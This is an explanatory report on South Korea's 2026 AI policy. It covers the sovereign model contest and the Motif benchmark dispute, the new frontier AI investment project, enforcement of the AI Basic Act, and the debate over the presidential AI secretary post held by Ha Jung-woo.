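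Lee was more critical of the expert panel. Ten people assessing written material controlled 35 points. He considered ten too small a sample, and outsiders could not reproduce the panel's reasoning. He wanted the state to measure usability by how often a model completes set tasks. He also criticised the ministry for explaining changes to the criteria only after making them, because contestants can see such flexibility as arbitrary power.

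The rival teams mostly criticized Motif. AfterQuery, an American company that finds where models do badly on benchmarks and supplies data to fix it, had announced that it was the "sole data partner" for Motif's model. Two of the tests on which AfterQuery advertised Motif's results are part of the current index. In *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변* (서, 2026), Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, said that the company had bought the data to make its model a better agent, and that the scores rose because the model improved. Nobody has established any cheating. Still, Motif's lead on the index may overstate its lead in ordinary use, and the company could help settle this by publishing its scores from before and after it used the data.

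In *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수*, 장, 김 and 이 (2026) report that an unnamed employee of a competing team conceded part of Motif's case. The employee said that nobody could tell how the ministry had picked the experts or what they had marked, and warned that giving benchmarks less weight would only give the panel more power.

It emerged on 10 September that the agency handling the objection had answered Motif's six-page statement with little more than the word "dismissed", according to 이데일리's *6장 입장문 냈는데…독파모 이의제기에 돌아온 정부 답변은 '기각' 한줄* (2026). The ministry promised to explain its reasons later. The decision may have been right on the merits, but a one-line answer was a poor way to defend a contest that already had a reputation for unclear rules.

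### How far from 95 percent?

Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, so the project's 95 percent target would be about 62. Motif, the project's best performer, scored 47 in August, or 72 percent of Claude's score, but is no longer in the contest. Of the remaining teams, Upstage reaches 57 percent, SK Telecom 54 and LG 48, so by this test the project is a long way from its target.

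The comparison is rough because the scores are three months apart and Artificial Analysis changes the make-up of its index. The Korean teams will also submit new models for the third round. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, whom Lee Seung-hyun cites, considers the index useful for broad comparisons but unsuitable for following trends, and says it is unclear what a given difference in points means. So a model with 72 percent of another's score is not necessarily 72 percent as capable. But even in August, Motif ranked only tenth, and the three survivors scored at least ten points lower than Motif.

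The models have improved since the first round, though. SK Telecom's new model scored an average of 32 percentage points higher than its predecessor on 14 benchmarks. Lim Woo-hyung, LG's co-head of research, acknowledged that LG's improvement might look gradual and attributed this to the move to a much larger model, which he called necessary to compete with the leaders (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

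### Second thoughts and a larger project

By late August the people in charge had doubts too. On the day Motif's objection became public, Bae questioned whether a system from a year and a half ago still made sense when AI changes every three to six months. Nam reported that Ha, newly back in government, said on 31 August that it was time to review whether the project was true to its purpose and still viable.

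On 8 September, Ha went further, saying that both rounds had shortcomings and that the Committee's experts would work with the ministry on better criteria and methods (안, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*). The first round took place while he was Senior Secretary, but he did not say what he would have done differently.

In October the ministry responded with a separate project for "frontier AI", meaning models among the most capable in the world. The existing contest will continue to its two finalists. The government has budgeted about 4.7 trillion won to invest in the new project as a shareholder, and it expects private investors to put in at least as much. Ryu said that 1,000 GPUs per team could not close the gap and that companies and experts agreed on concentrating resources, as 안 (2026) reported in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. His reasoning is a criticism of the original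 contest, which spread GPUs over several teams.

The target has also changed. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and aimed to come close to the best Chinese models. *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (박, 2026) described the goal as overtaking the open models of Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and presented this as an increase in ambition. The new goal is more ambitious in funding, but as long as those Chinese models trail the American ones by more than a few percent, overtaking them is easier than reaching 95 percent of the best models' performance.

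The new project has little visible connection to the post of Senior Secretary. Bae told parliament on 6 October that he had proposed it himself and discussed it with the presidential office and the finance authorities, as 서 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*. An opposition lawmaker said a draft budget had gone to the finance authorities on 29 May, a month after Ha resigned and three months before Lee Hae-min arrived.

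### The case for a national model

Ha argues mainly from the risk of further export controls like the one on Mythos 5. He adds that unequal access to leading models could create gaps in what countries can do. Bae calls frontier AI a national strategic asset, and Ryu speaks of national security.

The argument is sound but incomplete. A Korean model would still depend on the United States, because the teams train on Nvidia chips, which the United States can also restrict. Chinese models are another alternative to American ones, since their developers publish the weights and a company that has downloaded them can keep running them. Bae said that many Korean workplaces use such models and that the government had to take this seriously (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*). The case for a national model therefore depends largely on whether Korea should trust Chinese models with sensitive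 work. If it should not, a Korean model well short of the frontier could still be worth having.

The industrial argument is that only the United States and China can leave the race to private companies. Ha wants the state to help with laws and money while firms do the research. Supporters can cite Stanford University's AI Index, which counted eight "notable" Korean models in 2025, the third-highest number in the world, and the American research group Epoch AI, which listed all four second-round models as notable. These listings suggest that Korea has teams able to train large models, which it might have lost without publicly funded chips, but they do not show that anyone prefers the models.

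### The case against

Cost is the most common objection. The contest had used about 200 billion won by the time the government put it under review, and Korean developers were still falling behind the foreign giants, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 '독파모'…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). The state's share of the new project is more than twenty times that sum. Yet 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies did not know how the ministry would choose among them or what they would gain by taking part.

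Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party criticised the project at the parliamentary audit on 23 October. He put its total at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors, and warned that a company with that much capital could become a monopoly for a favoured few. He also feared that the government would press firms to invest, and asked why the ministry could not produce the document that had started the project. His request for records was reasonable. Bae admitted that officials had kept minutes of only some meetings.

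Bae defended changing the plan as a way to prevent favouritism. The ministry had first considered giving the work to the contest's two finalists, but each would then have received more than 10,000 GPUs, ten times as many as before. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) reports that the ministry decided on an open call instead. This is fairer to outsiders, including Naver and Motif, but makes winning the contest less valuable. Ryu was still considering what advantage, if any, the finalists should have.

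The other weakness is demand. The government plans to use the models in "AI for Everyone", a programme of free AI services that started with a chatbot and agents for public services. The programme gives priority to Korean models and allows foreign ones only where domestic technology is inadequate. Bahk (2026) reported in *AI access is now basic right, presidential aide says* that companies receive GPUs but must keep basic functions free even after the public computing runs out, and earn money from premium features.

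Ha hopes that use will generate data, that the data will improve the models, and that people will eventually pay enough for the state to withdraw. Kim Yong-beom, then chief of staff for policy, likewise said the state should help the market over barriers and "then step back". This plan depends on Koreans choosing these services over better-known foreign ones, and no round of the contest has tested whether they will. The ministry planned to open bidding for the frontier project as soon as parliament passed the 2027 budget and to choose where to invest around February, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). It would then be committing the larger sum just as the first contest's finalists are chosen, before either finalist has had much time to find users.

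## The AI Basic Act's start date and the debate over presidential control

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, while Ha was Senior Secretary, but he did not choose the date. Parliament had passed the Act in December 2024, six months before his post existed. The government could still decide how strictly to enforce it, and the Science Ministry set a grace period of at least a year in which it does not fine companies for breaches.

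### What the Act requires

The Act promotes and regulates the AI industry. Its duties apply to companies that develop AI and to those that build other firms' AI into their products, such as an online shop whose customer service chatbot runs on another company's language model. The Act does not cover a company merely because its staff use a chatbot to summarise internal documents, according to 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a lawyer's guide for businesses.

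The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. These include systems that decide or strongly influence who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment. Companies must check whether a product is high-impact before offering it, and can ask the Science Ministry for an official ruling.

Companies must also tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and label what generative AI produces. Realistic fake images, sound and video need a clearer notice.

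### More time or stricter enforcement?

Start-ups, industry bodies and some lawmakers wanted more time before the regulatory duties applied. Civil society groups objected that the Act did too little for people affected by AI, and a law without fines protects them even less. The grace period was a compromise between these demands, since companies had to comply from January but faced little risk of penalties if they failed to. The European Union instead postponed some of the rules themselves, delaying its duties for many high-risk systems until December 2027, though it applied its transparency rules on schedule in August 2026.

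Many companies were still confused eight months after the Act took effect. 조 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the Science Ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries by September, 212 of them about the transparency duties. This supports the industry's complaint that the rules were unclear, although companies that ask for advice are also trying to comply.

The ministry has started revising its guidelines on what counts as high-impact AI. It aims to publish them in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The grace period could end as early as 22 January. If it ended then and the guidelines were late, companies could face fines under criteria that officials were still rewriting. A longer grace period would avoid this, but people harmed by AI would have to wait longer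 for proper enforcement.

In November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, said that the Act left it unclear which companies had which duties. He also said that the procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims were inadequate when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Clearer rules would therefore help users as well as companies.

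Lawmakers have proposed both stricter and more lenient rules. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party wants the state to designate and supervise models that threaten national security or public safety. Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party would count systems that assign or manage work as high-impact. Kim Woo-young of the ruling Democratic Party would lift the labelling duty for minor edits such as colour correction. The two main parties therefore do not divide neatly over how strict the rules should be.

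Foreign opinion was also mixed. OpenAI (2025) praised the Act in general terms as a framework for competitiveness and public trust, in the same month that it signed its data centre agreements in Korea. *AI Security Strategy and South Korea’s Challenges*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, was more critical. It points out that the Act never uses the word "cybersecurity", and that the AI Safety Research Institute, which the Act provides for, had only 14 staff to evaluate models, develop technology, set standards and work with other countries. That is too few people to check many models, even under a strict law.

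### Ha and the Act

Ha could have argued for or against the grace period inside the presidential office, but the Science Ministry made the decision, so the grace period is weak evidence about his own record. In November 2026, as vice chair of the Committee, he said publicly that ministries should write their AI laws around the Act so that companies could plan and the public could feel safe (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*).

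On 6 November, the Committee adopted a "legislative framework" under which ministries should consider amending the Act or other existing laws before they propose new ones. The current parliament had produced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years, according to 박 (2026), *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*. The framework addresses a real problem, because a company could otherwise face different AI rules from several ministries, but it does not settle when the fines will start.

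### The case for steering AI from the presidential office

Supporters of presidential control say that AI changes too quickly for ordinary government. Digital Today reported that when Kang Hoon-sik announced Ha's appointment in June 2025, he quoted the president as saying that the private-sector expert who knew the field best should have authority and responsibility. A Senior Secretary can take a dispute straight to the president's staff, without waiting for one ministry to persuade another.

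This matters most for projects that several ministries share. If the Science Ministry wants hospital data to train medical AI, it has to negotiate with the Health Ministry, and each has its own programmes and budget to protect. The Senior Secretary doesn't represent a ministry and can speak for the president. The council of chief AI officers meets under that authority, and most of its members are vice ministers, who can commit their ministries to more than junior officials could.

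However, because the council meets so rarely, most coordination must depend on the Senior Secretary's personal contacts. Coordination can be quick when the Senior Secretary is well connected, but a successor does not inherit those contacts.

### The case against

The main objection is that too many people are in charge. When Bae took over as the Committee's acting vice chair in May 2026, he promised stable leadership "as the AI control tower". On 30 August Lee Hae-min said she would act as the control tower from the presidential office. The next day Ha called the Committee the country's highest control tower for AI policy (안, 2026, *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"*). Each may have meant a different kind of control, but ministries in a dispute need to know whose decision is final.

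The ministries also hold the budgets for AI programmes, so a Senior Secretary has to persuade them or get the president to intervene. Some in the industry thought that Ha may have concluded that an aide had limited power to build an AI industry. A separate AI ministry would have its own budget and permanent staff, but creating one would require legislation, and it would still have to bargain with the health, defence and industry ministries over their data and programmes.

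The arrangement also depends heavily on one person. Industry sources told Digital Today that it would be hard to find another candidate with Ha's combination of technical expertise and political skill.

At a panel on the government's first year, held by the technology newspaper ETNews in May 2026, participants thought the AI policies had prepared the country well, but wanted the control tower's role reshaped and the benefits spread beyond large companies and memory chips, according to 박 (2026), in *[AI 정책 좌담회]중소·중견기업 AX 확대…AI 컨트롤타워 역할 재편해야*. The panellists included the head of the Committee's security subcommittee, a senior official of a state agency that supports the IT industry, and Lee Hae-min, then a lawmaker. Some of the praise came from people close to the policy, which makes their wish to change how the government runs it more significant.

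### Ha and Lim leave

Ha and the Committee's vice chair, Lim Moon-young, left within about two weeks of each other to run for parliament. An official at a cloud company called Ha's decision "extremely bewildering", because the sovereign model project and the National AI Computing Center were unfinished. Companies taking part in national projects found it hard to predict what the government would do next.

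A Korea Times editorial called the resignation "more than a routine career move" and said it raised questions about the government's priorities and credibility. The Asia Business Daily's *[Reporter’s Notebook] AI Leaders Step Down in Less Than a Year* questioned the departing officials' sincerity, noting that Ha, as a candidate, was already promising the same top-three position that the president had promised a year earlier. The opposition called the presidential office a ["resume-building place"](Financial News).

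According to The Financial News (2026), the Democratic Party argued that the two men would bring AI expertise to parliament and strengthen regional AI industries. This was partly reasonable, because the top-three goal needs laws as well as programmes. But Ha lost his race, and less than three months later the president filled the vacant post with Lee Hae-min, one of parliament's best-informed members on AI. People in the industry then worried that parliament would lack expertise just as the Act needed follow-up laws. The party had gained Lim, but the exchange helped parliament much less than the party had promised.

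### Four months without a Senior Secretary

Complaints about the vacancy grew over the summer. By early June, the industry feared that the AI programme would lose momentum if the post stayed empty for long. In July, 유 (2026) asked in *'AI 3대 강국' 외치는데···사령탑은 언제 세울 건가* when the government would appoint someone to lead the policy it talked about so much.

ETNews published the most detailed criticism on 6 August, the hundredth day by its count. 박 (2026) reported in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* that industry and academia saw no progress towards an appointment and that hardly any candidates were being named. Other countries, including Britain, France and Japan, were pushing ahead with state-led programmes. But the article acknowledged that the government had begun building the National AI Computing Center and launched "AI for Everyone" during the vacancy.

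Bae continued much of this work. He had run LG AI Research, and companies trusted him to understand their needs. He had also accompanied the president on several foreign trips to promote Korean AI. But an industry source told Digital Today that he could not fully replace a Senior Secretary. His ministry was short of staff, and a government official told The Asia Business Daily that the mood had become unsettled since the two leaders left.

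Lee Seung-hyun, the Gachon University professor who criticised the model contest's expert panel, wrote in *[시론] AI 3강 달성...새 AI 컨트롤타워가 해야 할 일* (2026) that Korean strategy still assumed people would ask chatbots questions, while companies abroad were handing whole tasks to AI agents. He wanted the state to buy completed tasks instead of software licences, and to audit the records of what agents had done. A Senior Secretary would plausibly have raised such questions sooner, but the AI Action Plan dates from February, when Ha was still in office, so the vacancy explains at most why nobody updated it.

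### Did the vacancy cause the delays?

The Committee's review of the first quarter of 2026 found that 38 of the AI Action Plan's 326 recommendations, or 12 percent, needed more work. The quarter ended four weeks before Ha resigned, so the vacancy cannot have caused these problems. Some of the 38 lacked detail. Those involving several ministries needed ways to coordinate, and officials agreed they had to keep pressing for money in the next year's budget, according to The Asia Business Daily.

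On 1 June the Committee's online dashboard flagged 110 recommendations, or 34 percent, as at risk. The dashboard counts everything close to or past its deadline, including work that may still finish on time, while the review assessed whether the work was going to plan. The higher figure therefore does not mean that the number of problems had nearly tripled in two months.

Most of the 110 involved more than one ministry. Medical training data, for example, concerns the science, health and defence ministries, and AI chips concern both science and industry. The same weakness had appeared in the first-quarter review, so poor cooperation between ministries probably predated the vacancy. The vacancy is still likely to have made it worse, because the person who left had mainly been responsible for settling such disputes.

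The vacancy may have delayed the legislative framework. The Committee discussed it on 14 May, at the first meeting Bae chaired, but did not adopt it until 6 November, two months after Ha's return. Rules that apply to every ministry take time to agree in any case, so the vacancy may not explain the whole delay.

Projects with one clear owner did better. Without a Senior Secretary, the Science Ministry chose the companies for its second GPU purchase and started building the Center. In July the prime minister, Han Seong-sook, announced that 47 central government bodies would get an AI-based work system by the end of the year (안, 2026, *이재명 정부 2년차, “손에 잡히는 성과” 속도전…연말까지 47개 중앙기관에 '온-AI' 도입*). The post therefore seems to matter less for buying chips than for getting ministries to share data and money.

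### The "revolving door"

The People Power Party attacked Ha's return ten weeks before it happened. On 20 June, when Ha was a leading candidate for the Committee's vice chair, the party's chief spokesman, Park Sung-hoon, told the president to drop a "revolving door" appointment that he said treated the public with contempt, according to Edaily's *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 검토에…국힘 "국민 우습게 아는 회전문 인사"* (2026). The party had just fought Ha in an election and had an obvious interest in making the charge. It still has some force, because Ha left a senior post for politics, lost, and returned to a related post that had also been empty for months.

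Kang Hoon-sik defended the choice on grounds of ability. He said that the president's office had considered a range of people, and that Ha was known at home and abroad as an AI expert, had helped launch the Committee and knew its work. This is a good argument for Ha's competence, and he needed little time to learn the job, but it does not address the complaint that the government had let him go in the first place.

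Ha promised to dispel the criticism with results and said his experience in Busan would help him make AI policy (Edaily, 2026, *"회전문 비판, 성과로 불식"…하정우 "부산서의 경험 AI 정책 자산"*). The campaign may have taught him what voters want from AI. But results will take years, and he will share credit with Lee Hae-min, Bae and the companies involved.

His return also added to Naver's presence at the top of government. Han Seong-sook, the prime minister, is a former chief executive of the company. The Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyung Hoon* reported her first appointment, as minister for small businesses, in June 2025. People can reasonably worry that having two former Naver executives in such positions will give the company's view of AI extra weight, even if neither does it a favour. Naver's removal from the model contest does not settle this worry, because the government could still hear the company's ideas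 before others'.

### Who does what since August

The 30 August appointments kept the three-way division of work, with Lee Hae-min coordinating the ministries, Ha in charge of long-term strategy and Bae running the programmes. An industry source told 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* that the three officials' different backgrounds could help connect planning with execution if they kept their roles distinct.

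Others in the industry feared that several offices would review the same project and that decisions would take more steps. Lee Hae-min's duties beyond AI will also take up her time. The new presidential secretary for megaprojects, Lee Won-ju, should relieve her of some large energy and industrial projects, but he is one more official ministries have to consult. Because she comes from a smaller party, Lee Hae-min may have to work harder to win the ruling party's support.

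The roles began to overlap almost at once. In his inaugural speech on 31 August, Ha said that the Committee would actively settle disputes between ministries, which was supposed to be Lee's job. He also planned to check personally whether the megaprojects were leading to investment and growth, although the president had just appointed a secretary to carry them out. In September the government strengthened the staff below them, sending an experienced policy official to the Science Ministry and someone who had run large AI programmes to the Committee (김, 2026, *'정책통' 엄열·'실행력' 김경만…국가 AI 컨트롤타워 실무 투톱 구축*). On 6 November the Committee added seven task forces to advance its main projects. The task forces may speed up work that has stalled between ministries, but they also bring the Committee closer to running programmes, which is the Science Ministry's job.
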